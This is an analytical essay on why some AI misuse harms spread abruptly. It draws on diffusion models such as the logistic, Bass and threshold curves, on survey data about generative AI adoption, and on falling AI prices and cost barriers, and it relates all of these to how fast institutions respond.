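# Why some AI misuse risks appear abruptly, and how far adoption dynamics predict them

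## What it means for an AI misuse risk to appear abruptly

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do something harmful or forbidden by the rules that apply to the user. Examples include a student handing in a chatbot's essay as their own work and a fraudster cloning a stranger's voice. Some kinds of misuse went from rare to common within months of the tools reaching the public, while others that experts had warned about for years have spread slowly or hardly at all. Sociologists' and economists' models of how new products and habits spread offer one way to explain the difference.

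The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that rapid progress in what AI can do makes it possible for some risks to "emerge in leaps". Its example is academic cheating with general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that can perform many different tasks), a risk that went "from negligible to widespread within a year". Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who wrote the report, after governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit agreed to support one.

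The claim includes no figure, and how far student surveys support it is a separate question. It also covers only cheating with AI, not cheating overall. Students copied from each other and paid essay writers long before chatbots. When AI merely replaces an older way of doing the same harm, which is called substitution, the total amount of harm may not change.

Because AI may advance in leaps, governments face what Bengio calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may already have spread or become irreversible. The faster a risk emerges, the less governments can manage it by reacting and the more useful preparation becomes. While the evidence is incomplete, officials cannot even be sure that the risk hasn't already emerged. The same problem affected Bengio's report.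 Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach, so Bengio had to add a note at the front.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that their aim is to help policymakers through this dilemma, and they place more emphasis on the evidence. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They attribute this mainly to two things: tests that developers run before release do not reliably predict what happens in the world, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Laws also change more slowly than the best systems, which improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and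 implement. Some existing rules, for instance, decide how strictly to treat a model by how much computing power went into training it. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which such rules do not count.

So a government can fail to respond to a harm in time because the harm develops quickly or because the government learns of it late. These causes call for different remedies, and telling them apart takes some care about whether the harm itself changed or only the government's knowledge of it.

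### From capability to recorded harm

People who say an AI risk has arrived may mean that a model can now do the harmful task, that would-be misusers can get access to such a model, that a certain number of them are using it harmfully, or that the harm is showing up in police files, surveys and news reports. Each of these can change without the others changing.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe AI misuse as a causal chain. Developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has further impact. In their example, a criminal automates spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient). The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into a company's sensitive files, and the impact comes later, perhaps when a foreign state buys weapons information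 found there. To study how risks appear, we need to add one more link, which is that the harm gets recorded. Here, the company has to notice the break-in, and then somebody has to report it.

Access to AI can widen without any change in capability. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues cite a company that offered the same performance two years later for a tenth of the price. Access can also widen by accident, as when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. It can also widen quickly. ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch and 100 million within two months.

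People may not misuse an AI model even when it is capable of helping them and they have access to it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests provide evidence about what a model might help someone do, but they don't measure how many novices have tried. Similarly, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text in experiments, yet the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread.

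Records of AI misuse are a poor guide to how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on their frequency. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, because it takes its entries from news reports and so includes only what journalists found newsworthy.

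Narayanan's slides for the World Bank list a different measure for each stage of ordinary AI use: benchmarks for capabilities, uplift studies for products (which compare people working with and without the tool), surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later stage in which society adapts. Misuse is harder to measure at nearly every stage after the first, since people who cheat or commit fraud have reasons to lie in surveys. Capabilities are therefore the best measured but the furthest from the harm, so a steep rise in benchmark scores is poor evidence that misuse is about to become common.

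### When a harm counts as abrupt

A harm is abrupt when its takeover time is shorter than the response time of those who must deal with it, whether or not anyone was surprised. An adoption curve shows the share of potential users who have taken up a tool or practice over time. Its takeover time is how long it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the share at which it levels off. An institution's response time is how long it needs to notice a harm, decide what to do and put a countermeasure in place.

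As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the students at a university will end up using a chatbot to write assessed work if nothing is done. The takeover time is then the time it takes for use to grow from 4% of students to 36%, say eight months. If the university needs eighteen months from the 4% mark to notice, decide and redesign its assessments, the harm is abrupt for that university, because the new assessments arrive after nearly everyone who was going to cheat this way has started. A university that could do the same in four months would have its new assessments in place when about 20% of students were involved.

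Abruptness therefore depends on both the harm and the institution responding to it. The same spread can be abrupt for a legislature and manageable for a company that can change its product in a week. An institution can also make a harm less abrupt by responding faster, even if the harm spreads just as quickly. It also matters when the institution notices the harm. A university already watching for chatbot essays can start responding earlier than one that first reads about them in the newspaper. The definition does not cover whether the countermeasure works.

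Abruptness is easily confused with a step, which is a change of level tied to a dated event, such as a product release. ChatGPT's launch was a step in access, but the misuse that followed could have built up gradually. A harm can also appear abruptly without being tied to a dated event.

Whether a harm is surprising depends on what people expected. In a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and the harms known as "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, while election manipulation, which many had predicted was imminent, had not materialised. A surprising harm can still develop gradually over a decade, and one that everyone expected can be abrupt if nobody prepared for it.

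The size of a risk is also separate from how abruptly it appears. A practice that at most one person in ten thousand will ever adopt can reach that level in a month, which is abrupt but, depending on the practice, perhaps minor. A single attack with an engineered pathogen could do enormous harm without any meaningful adoption curve.

### The argument that some harms will outrun the response

With these terms in place, the case for expecting abrupt harms has four premises.

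1. The use of a new tool or practice follows an S-shaped adoption curve: slow at first, then fast, then level. The middle stretch can be steep.
2. Would-be misusers face barriers, meaning anything they must spend or overcome: money, skill, time, access, or the risk of getting caught. Each person has a personal threshold, which may be a barrier height low enough to start at. One cheap and easy product can bring a barrier down past many people's thresholds at once.
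3. Users recruit users. In social contagion, each person's chance of starting rises with the number of others who have started; a personal threshold can also be a share of others already doing it. Sometimes there is a tipping point, a level of use above which the practice grows by itself and below which it dies out.
4. Records trail behind the harm. The delay between a harm happening and its appearing in reports or statistics is the detection lag, and institutions that react to reports start late by at least that much.

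Therefore some harms become common before anyone responds.

The S-curve gives the shape of adoption but not its speed, since its formulas allow a takeover time of weeks or of half a century. Either falling barriers or recruitment alone can make a curve steep. For example, a scammer can take up a better tool without copying friends. Detection lag lengthens the response time, so a harm can be abrupt even when adoption is only fairly fast, provided the people responsible for responding find out late enough.

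None of the four premises requires AI to get better, whereas Bengio attributes leaps to rapid progress in capability. A free website, a simpler app or a price cut could set off the same sequence even if the best models did not improve. The cheating example fits both accounts, because ChatGPT could write well and anyone could use it through a chat window. If leaps in capability drive leaps in harm, testing models before release should give some warning. If access and imitation drive them, a warning would have to come from monitoring prices, apps and classrooms, and the cause could still be a model that passed its tests years ago.

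The argument shows only that abrupt harms are possible, not that they are frequent or which ones to expect, and each premise can fail in a given case. Lowering one barrier has little effect if another remains. In January 2025 Bengio noted that real attempts to make biological or chemical weapons still required substantial resources and expertise beyond what a chatbot supplies. The premise about records also weakens the evidence for the others, because if records lag behind the harm and then catch up all at once, the statistics will show a jump even if the harm grew steadily.

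### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will arrive gradually, however fast the models improve, because they can arrive only as fast as people, firms and institutions change what they do. For general-purpose technologies, that has taken decades. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption grows), and they see speed limits at every stage.

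On this view, releasing a product to everyone overnight does not mean that everyone has learned to use it. In August 2024, according to one study, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Productivity gains from electric power were also hard to find for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they could benefit from the new motors.

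Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is mainly about the economy and high-stakes uses such as medicine, where safety checks slow adoption. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that regulation would be harder if adoption were so fast that regulators could not intervene in time, which is very close to abruptness as defined here. They had seen no case of this in consequential tasks, and they call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to watch. The disagreement is therefore about whether misuse faces the same friction as productive use.

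AI misuse may not always spread as slowly as the adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe, for two reasons. First, much of the friction they describe falls on organisations and on people who care about getting things right, who must validate a system for safety, redesign a workflow, or draw out knowledge that staff have never written down. A student using a chatbot to cheat on an essay due tomorrow does none of this. Second, hours of use are the right measure for productivity, but for many kinds of misuse the number of people matters more. A student who cheats with a chatbot on one evening each term adds almost nothing to total hours of use but still counts as one person who cheated. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures of 40 per cent of adults and a few per cent of work hours could therefore both hold in a country where a particular misuse has spread very fast. Misuse that needs an organisation,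 such as a fraud business with staff and payment channels, looks more like the cases they have in mind.

They also argue that widespread misuse need not cause widespread harm, and this objection does not refute that argument. They have little faith in training models to refuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. They prefer to rely on email filters, browser warnings and operating-system protections, which defenders have built up over decades against human attackers and can adapt to AI-assisted ones. If all phishers took up AI within a month but the filters still worked, the number of people robbed might barely change. This argument works for harms that already have such a defence between the misuse and the victim. Coursework had much less protection. Software that tries to recognise AI-written text exists, but Bengio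 describes the existing methods as limited and prone to mistakes.

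## Adoption curves: how steady spread can look like a jump

The argument that harms can appear abruptly starts from the premise that new practices spread along an S-shaped curve. The sociologist Everett Rogers did the most to establish this idea in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which drew together studies of how new products and habits spread. Rogers divided people by how early they adopt something: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). Because few people adopt very early or very late and most adopt in between, the total number of users, plotted over time, forms an S.

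The percentages are a convention. Rogers assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve and cut it at fixed distances from the average, so every innovation that spreads all the way has 2.5% innovators by definition. The scheme doesn't specify whether the first 16% of people take two weeks or a decade to adopt.

Rogers argued that innovations spread faster when they beat what people used before (relative advantage), fit existing habits and values (compatibility), are easy to understand and use (low complexity), let people try them cheaply (trialability) and produce results that others can see (observability). For a student in a hurry, an essay-writing chatbot does well on most of these. It is faster than writing the essay unaided, suits homework that students already do on a laptop, needs only a typed request and is free to try, though using it may conflict with some students' values. Observability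 is mixed, because friends may notice the time saved while the student hides the method from everybody else.

A large relative advantage does not always lead to adoption. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) retell Rogers's example of the keyboard layout that August Dvorak designed in 1932. They describe it as far more convenient than QWERTY, yet typists never switched, even after computers removed the paper jams that had justified QWERTY. So a tool that does a job better, including a harmful job, can go unused for decades.

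### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. It follows from one rule:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

Here F is the share of the ceiling that adoption has reached, t is time, dF/dt is the speed at which F rises, and r is the growth rate. New users arrive in proportion to the people already using the tool (F) and the people who have yet to start (1 − F). The rule gives this curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

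Here m is the time when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and e is about 2.718. While F is small, 1 − F is close to one, so use doubles about every (ln 2)/r units of time, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth then slows as potential users run out.

Use takes (ln 81)/r to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, or about 6.3 times its early doubling time. This takeover time is a little over six months if use initially doubles every month, and a little over six years if it doubles every year.

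At a hypothetical university, 10,000 students will eventually use a chatbot for assessed work. Ten of them, or 0.1%, use it at the start, and the number doubles monthly at first. About 80 use it after three months and about 600 after six. The number passes 10% of the eventual total just before the end of the seventh month, and staff could easily have missed all the use up to then. Nearly 1,700 students start in the tenth month alone, and about 8,000 use the chatbot by the end of the first year.

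The value of r never changed, and the growth rate per existing user fell the whole time. No new product came out in the ninth month, and students did not become less honest. A lecturer at this university would still say that cheating exploded in the spring. If the university reviews its rules once a year, it will count 10 users at one review and 8,000 at the next, which looks like a step.

### The Bass model

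The logistic curve needs somebody to start it, since zero users recruit nobody. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in 1969 by adding people who adopt without any prompting from other users:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F again stands for the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The term p + qF is the rate at which each remaining person takes up the product. The p part stays the same however many others have adopted, so it covers advertising, news coverage and personal initiative. The qF part grows with the number of users, and q sets how strongly. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, in its 2025 forecasts of self-driving cars, uses the standard names: p is the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. The curve alone is not enough to tell whether a fitted q reflects real imitation.

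Solving the equation for a product that starts with no users gives:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, the number of new adopters per month or year rises to a peak and then falls. Langrené and colleagues give the time of the peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q). If q is no larger than p, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, with no quiet early stage.

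Both p and q are rates, so their values depend on the unit of time. Typical values for consumer goods are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. As an illustration, a free app might have p = 0.02 and q = 0.8 a month, though nobody has measured these values for any AI tool. The app's q would be 9.6 a year, about 25 times the figure for consumer goods. The table compares the typical consumer good and the app with the monthly-doubling logistic curve, which starts at 0.1% of its ceiling.

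| Curve | Time to fastest growth | Takeover time (10% to 90%) | Share of ceiling after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass, typical consumer goods | 6.2 years | 9.5 years | 4% |
| Bass, illustrative free app | 4.5 months | 5.1 months | over 99% |
| Logistic, doubling monthly at first | 10 months | 6.3 months | 80% |

An institution that reviews its policies once a year has plenty of time to respond as the consumer goods spread. At its first three reviews, 4%, 9% and 15% of eventual buyers have adopted them, and even in the peak year only about 11% of eventual buyers join. The free app's adoption runs from start to finish between two reviews, with a fifth of all eventual users starting in the peak month.

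The same equation can produce either history, depending on the rates. Forecasters often borrow the rates for a new product from earlier ones. The self-driving car forecasts use p = 0.002 a year for every level of automation, a number taken from studies of earlier car technology. Fitting the curve to a product's own early sales can be worse. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to early data missed later adoption by 47% on average.

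### How fast people took up generative AI

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The best record of its spread in the United States is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In August and November 2024 they surveyed online more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64, copying the wording the US government had used since 1984 to ask about computers. They weighted the answers to match the population, then repeated the questions on a different survey panel and got nearly the same result.

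Their result, about two years after ChatGPT's launch, matches the 40% of adults that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Only 9.2% had used generative AI every day in the previous week. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults three years after the IBM PC came out, and 70% after 22 years. Internet use rose from 20% in its second year of commercial use to 60% in its seventh.

These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues date personal computers from 1981, although three popular models went on sale in 1977, and the earlier date would make computer adoption look even slower. Dating generative AI from ChatGPT's release leaves out the years when developers could already use GPT-3.

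Generative AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. At work, 27% of employees used generative AI after two years, against 25% for computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. Bick and colleagues think low cost is one likely reason, since a computer was an expensive purchase and many AI tools are free. Students and lone fraudsters can also start using these tools without an expensive purchase.

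Growth has been steady since then. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, publishes the same economists' quarterly results as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Use rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, about ten percentage points a year, and no quarter added more than four points. The series starts higher than the 2024 paper's figure for roughly the same months, so the two should not be joined. Use at work, in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, dipped from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 and then climbed every quarter to 45.2%.

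The spread of generative AI was probably abrupt for legislatures by the definition used here, because adoption rose from very little to about 40% in two years. Since 2024, the spread has not been abrupt for anyone who checks once a year.

#### Different groups, different curves

National averages hide faster adoption within some groups. Across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, 36.8% of people used generative AI in 2025, according to figures compiled by the think tank ITIF (2026). The share was above 75% among students aged 16 and over, but 14% among people aged 55 to 75. Use among students rose from almost nothing to three quarters in about three years at most.

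National averages can hide very abrupt adoption within groups. If a country consists of ten equal groups, and each goes from no use to full use within six months, one group after another, national adoption rises steadily by ten points every half-year for five years. A teacher or a bank that deals with only one of the groups sees the whole change in six months. Predicting whether a misuse will appear abruptly therefore requires the adoption curve for the people who might commit it, but most published surveys cover the whole population.

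Whether a survey counts firms or workers matters just as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), by Jeffrey Allen of the San Francisco Fed, compares two surveys. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Many employees evidently started using AI before their employers adopted it.

#### A jump that may be a matter of measurement

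One survey did show something like a jump in spring 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that weekly use of AI chatbots among US adults rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, an estimated 35.6 million more people. The figures come from Edison Research at SSRS (2026), which interviewed about 1,000 adults. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so the 13-point rise needs another explanation.

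Over the same three months, the quarterly tracker, which has about 5,000 respondents, rose from 57.9% to 61.8%. The tracker counts anyone aged 18 to 64 who uses generative AI, while Edison counts adults of any age who used an AI platform in the past week. One guess is that many occasional users became weekly users, which would raise Edison's figure a lot without changing the tracker's. People would then be using the tools more often without many new people starting, but someone who saw only the Edison figures would report a surge in adoption.

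Other surveys fit the steadier picture. Gallup found that the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, or about eleven points a year (survey of 23,717 people, reported by Tech Newsday, 2026).

### AI text in public documents

Instead of relying on surveys, researchers can look for AI writing in documents. AI-assisted writing in consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job adverts and government press releases rose quickly after ChatGPT's launch, then levelled off. Perhaps most people who wanted AI help with such documents were already using it. Newer models' writing may also be harder to distinguish from human prose, so use could have kept growing while the measured share stayed flat.

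In the most thorough measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages archived between 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-detection software on each page and corrected for its mistakes. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, to estimate how often the software wrongly flags human writing, and collections of text of known origin to estimate how often it misses AI writing.

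They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. So AI text was still spreading at an increasing rate across the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues note that, at the time, the marketing firm Graphite found a roughly stable AI share among newly published English-language articles.

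Both can be true because Graphite counted new articles, while Visokay and colleagues counted everything online. If 40% of new pages contain AI text every year, the share of all pages containing it will keep climbing towards 40%. That explains continued growth but not faster growth. Differences in what each study covered may explain the rest, since 79% of the increase came from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Only 12% of pages on the most-linked sites contained AI text, against 28% on the least-linked.

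Measures of harm can cause the same confusion. Police and platforms often count the accumulated total, such as the number of fake images in circulation, and that total can keep growing after the number of people adding to it has levelled off.

### Where the S-curve stops helping

The basic Bass model assumes that a product doesn't change and that its number of eventual users is fixed. Neither assumption holds for generative AI, because the models keep improving and each improvement can make them useful to more people.

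Estimates of adoption speed depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. A logistic curve drawn through the first and last points of the quarterly tracker has a takeover time of about eleven years if every adult eventually uses generative AI, but about five years if use levels off at 70%. There is some evidence for the 70% ceiling. The Next Web (2026) reported a Pew finding that 51% of US adults did not use AI chatbots and that 60% of those non-users gave lack of interest as the reason. If none of the uninterested adults ever changes their mind, about 30% of all adults will remain non-users.

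Neither curve fits the whole history, though. Extended backwards, the eleven-year curve reaches 10% of its ceiling in 2019 and the five-year curve in 2021, both before ChatGPT existed. Growth must have been much faster in the first two years than it has been since, so a forecast based on either period would have been badly wrong about the other.

The ceiling on adoption also varies by occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for, and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one in six. A Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) column on these results reports that adoption ranged from 5% among animal caretakers to 87% among computer and information research scientists.

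These ceilings may rise without any change in the technology. Workers who had used generative AI for longer used it for more tasks, and those encouraged to use it at work were more likely to use it at home too. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning the tool takes a one-off effort, after which people can apply it elsewhere with little extra effort. If that is right, somebody who learned to use a chatbot for work emails has already done most of the learning needed to misuse it. A misuse that needs nothing more than a chatbot could then spread through existing users much faster than chatbots spread through the population. The surveys do not test this because they included no questions about misuse.

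Modellers have extended the Bass equation to address some of these problems. Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which price changes speed up or slow adoption, another in which each generation of a product takes users from the one before, and a third in which some adopters quit. Each extension adds parameters to estimate, and a model with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any adoption history.

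An S-curve is weak evidence about its own cause. Imitation produces one, but so does a falling price, if people differ in what they are willing to pay and most are somewhere in the middle, or news that reaches most people at about the same time. Several other formulas, including the Gompertz and Richards curves, also produce similar shapes. Finding that some misuse followed an S-curve therefore shows that it started slowly, sped up and levelled off, but gives little guidance on whether to make the tool more expensive, discourage copying or do nothing.

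Some adoption does not follow an S at all. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, write use as the sum of novelty, which fades, and usefulness, which people discover gradually:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

In the formula, A is the share of people using the tool, N₀ is the share who try it at launch out of curiosity, α is the rate at which they drop it, U is the share who will eventually find it useful, and β is the rate at which they find that out. Suppose 20% of people try a tool at launch and drop it at a rate of 0.5 a month, while 40% will eventually find it useful, at a rate of 0.05 a month. Use halves to about 10% within four months and then climbs slowly towards 40%. An official who checked at launch and again four months later would conclude that the fad was over. The formula shows only that this pattern is mathematically possible, since Alpay and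 Alpay's main example uses made-up data.

Growth can also end in a crash. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) simulated ten linked technologies, where growth in one enlarges the market for its neighbours and investment follows demand. With modest investment and weak links, each market overshot a little and then settled. With stronger investment or stronger links, demand went through irregular booms and busts that grew larger until it collapsed to nothing. They compare this pattern with trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people bought and sold in huge numbers in 2021.

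The simulation is only distantly related to misuse, because it links technologies rather than people, and Roman and Bertolotti chose its numbers to illustrate the behaviour, not to fit any market. It does show that fast growth need not end at the stable ceiling that the logistic and Bass curves assume. A harm that booms and collapses would also be awkward for an institution that responds slowly, because its countermeasure could arrive after the collapse and get the credit for it.

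## Cost barriers: why many people can start misusing a tool at once

The Bass model attributes most fast adoption to imitation, but a practice can also spread quickly among people who have never heard of one another when a barrier that held many of them back falls.

In the early 1960s, economists usually explained the slow adoption of a new machine by assuming that it would pay for every firm but that some hadn't heard of it yet. The economic historian Paul David came to doubt this while studying the spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. As David recalls in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003), news of the reaper was spreading across the region, but the machine wasn't worth buying for many farmers. It saved wages at harvest but was a large fixed expense, so it paid only on farms with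 enough grain to cut. Farmers with the most grain bought first. Others followed once the reaper became cheaper relative to labour and its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, had improved the design.

### Thresholds and the speed of new use

David's explanation is a threshold model, which economists also call a probit model, after a statistical technique based on the bell curve. Each person has a personal threshold, here the highest price at which they would start, and they start as soon as the price falls that far. If c(t) is the price at time t, the share of potential users who have started is:

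D(t) = 1 − F(c(t))

F(c) is the share of people whose threshold lies below c. The speed at which new people start is then:

dD/dt = f(c) × (−dc/dt)

Here f(c) is the density of thresholds at the current price, meaning how many people have a threshold close to it, and −dc/dt is how fast the price is falling. The price can fall for years through a range that contains almost nobody's threshold, and then most potential users can start within months, even though the price is falling no faster.

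In an invented example, the price of an AI tool falls by about 17.5% a month, from $100 to $1 over 24 months. Two groups of would-be misusers both have a median threshold of $10, and thresholds in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In the clustered group, the standard deviation is 0.2 log10 units, so about two thirds of thresholds lie between $6 and $16. In the scattered group, it is 1.0, so about two thirds lie between $1 and $100.

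| Month | Price | Clustered group: share using | Scattered group: share using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 6 | $32 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 9 | $18 | 11% | 40% |
| 12 | $10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | $5.60 | 89% | 60% |
| 18 | $3.20 | 99% | 69% |
| 24 | $1 | over 99.9% | 84% |

The clustered group goes from 10% to 90% adoption in about six months. The scattered group would need about 31 months, longer than the whole price fall. A sixth of its members already use the tool at $100, and a sixth still find it too expensive at $1. For a university that needs a year to respond, the same fall in price would cause an abrupt harm in the clustered group and a gradual, manageable increase in harm in the scattered one.

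In general, the takeover time is 2.56 × s/v, where s is the spread of thresholds and v is the speed at which the price falls, both in log10 units. Halving the spread shortens the takeover as much as doubling the speed at which the price falls. If everyone had the same threshold, they would all start on the same day. David makes the same point about firms.

David also shows that a threshold model can produce exactly the logistic curve. This happens when thresholds follow a log-logistic distribution (close to the bell curve used here) and the price falls at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate is then r = γλ, where γ measures how tightly the thresholds cluster and λ is the rate at which the price falls. A growth rate that looks like evidence of users recruiting users can therefore arise among people who have no contact with each other.

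The spread of people's price thresholds is hard to measure for misuse, since few people will tell a surveyor the price at which they would start committing fraud. This is a guess, but the spread may be narrow among students on the same course, who have similar budgets, laptops and deadlines, and wider among fraudsters worldwide. A person's threshold can also depend on how many others have already started, so imitation can still play a part.

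Firms also have a reason to delay buying a machine if they expect its price to fall, but this reason mostly doesn't apply to AI tools. In David and Olsen's 1984 extension of the threshold model, a firm waits until the profit it loses by waiting matches the interest it saves plus the expected fall in price. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, interest is 5% a year and the price is falling at 40% a year. The firm should wait until the machine would earn it about $450 a year, although $50 would cover the interest. Someone who pays for a chatbot by the month, or uses it for free, loses nothing when the price drops later and so has no reason to wait.

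In 1979, the economist Stephen Davies found that new production methods spread more slowly in British industries where firms were typically small and where the investment took longer to pay back, according to David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*. By this reasoning, using a chatbot to write essays should spread quickly because students benefit the same evening, while a fraud that needs months of preparation should spread more slowly.

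### When several barriers stand in the way

Money is only one of the barriers to misusing a tool. People can trade some barriers against each other, for instance by paying a programmer when they can't write the code themselves. Where no such trade is possible, people start only when every barrier is low enough for them.

Suppose that 10,000 people have a motive for some misuse. Of these, 95% can afford it, 90% have the time, 90% can get access to the tool and 80% would accept the risk, but only 2% have the skill. If these traits are unrelated, about 123 people can do it (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02). Making the tool free would raise the number to about 130, while a version that needs no skill would raise it to more than 6,000.

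The result is more misleading when two barriers are high. If access to the tool were also limited to 2% of people, only three of the 10,000 could start. An easy version would raise that to about 137, and open access would then raise it to about 6,800. Anyone counting cases would probably blame open access for the whole surge, though it would have done little before the easy version existed. Real barriers also overlap. If the people without the skill are also the most afraid of getting caught, removing the need for skill lets fewer of them start.

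*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes how software could generate fairly realistic faces of non-existent people for well over a year before websites let anybody do so instantly, without technical skill. Malicious users had already been setting up fake accounts with photographs of real people, which investigators could trace with a reverse image search. A generated face has no original to find, so the websites lowered both the skill needed and the risk of detection. By contrast, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, which Ovadya and Whittlestone thought made harmful use vastly less likely. They didn't count fake accounts or doctored videos, so the comparison supports the idea that lower barriers make misuse more likely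 but doesn't show how large the effect was.

They add that misusers have to know about a tool and believe it will help them. Publicity, including publicity meant as a warning, can remove this barrier for many people at once, even years after the tool became cheap and easy to use.

Some barriers to misuse have nothing to do with AI. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that somebody who uses AI to design a toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to make it, and that a propaganda campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic. Governments already restrict some of those ingredients, and a platform could make authentic-looking accounts harder to get by checking identity documents or charging a small fee. Such measures can hold back misuse even when the AI is free.

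### Gradual falls and steps

When a price falls gradually, people become ready to start one after another, in order of their thresholds, but when it drops suddenly, everyone whose threshold lies between the old and new prices becomes ready at once. If the price in the example dropped from $32 to $3.20 overnight instead of over a year, nearly all of the clustered group and 38% of the scattered group would become ready to start on the same day. They would still have to hear about the change, so use would not rise overnight, but a wide spread of thresholds would no longer slow it down.

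The risk of misuse can rise abruptly when a developer cuts a price, releases a new product, drops a safeguard or publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run it. It can also rise when a company launches a product with weak safeguards, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok, which users prompted to alter photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed.

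Gradual progress often reaches users in steps, because companies change their prices and products on particular days. Price records from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, list GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens (chunks of text, each about three quarters of a word) in November 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored slightly higher on the same knowledge test, came out in March 2023 at $2. Over several years these changes look like a smooth decline, but everyone willing to pay more than $2 and less than $20 could start using a model this capable on the same day.

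Steps also differ in whether anyone can reverse them. A company can raise its price, withdraw a product or restore a safeguard, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the tendency of access to widen and stay wide an "access ratchet", and open weights are its clearest example.

### How fast the price of AI is falling

Epoch AI tracked the price of matching leading models' scores on six tests from November 2021 to February 2025. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher than GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million tokens. Over the whole period, the price of matching GPT-4's score on that test fell about 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year, so Epoch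 AI was unsure that they would continue.

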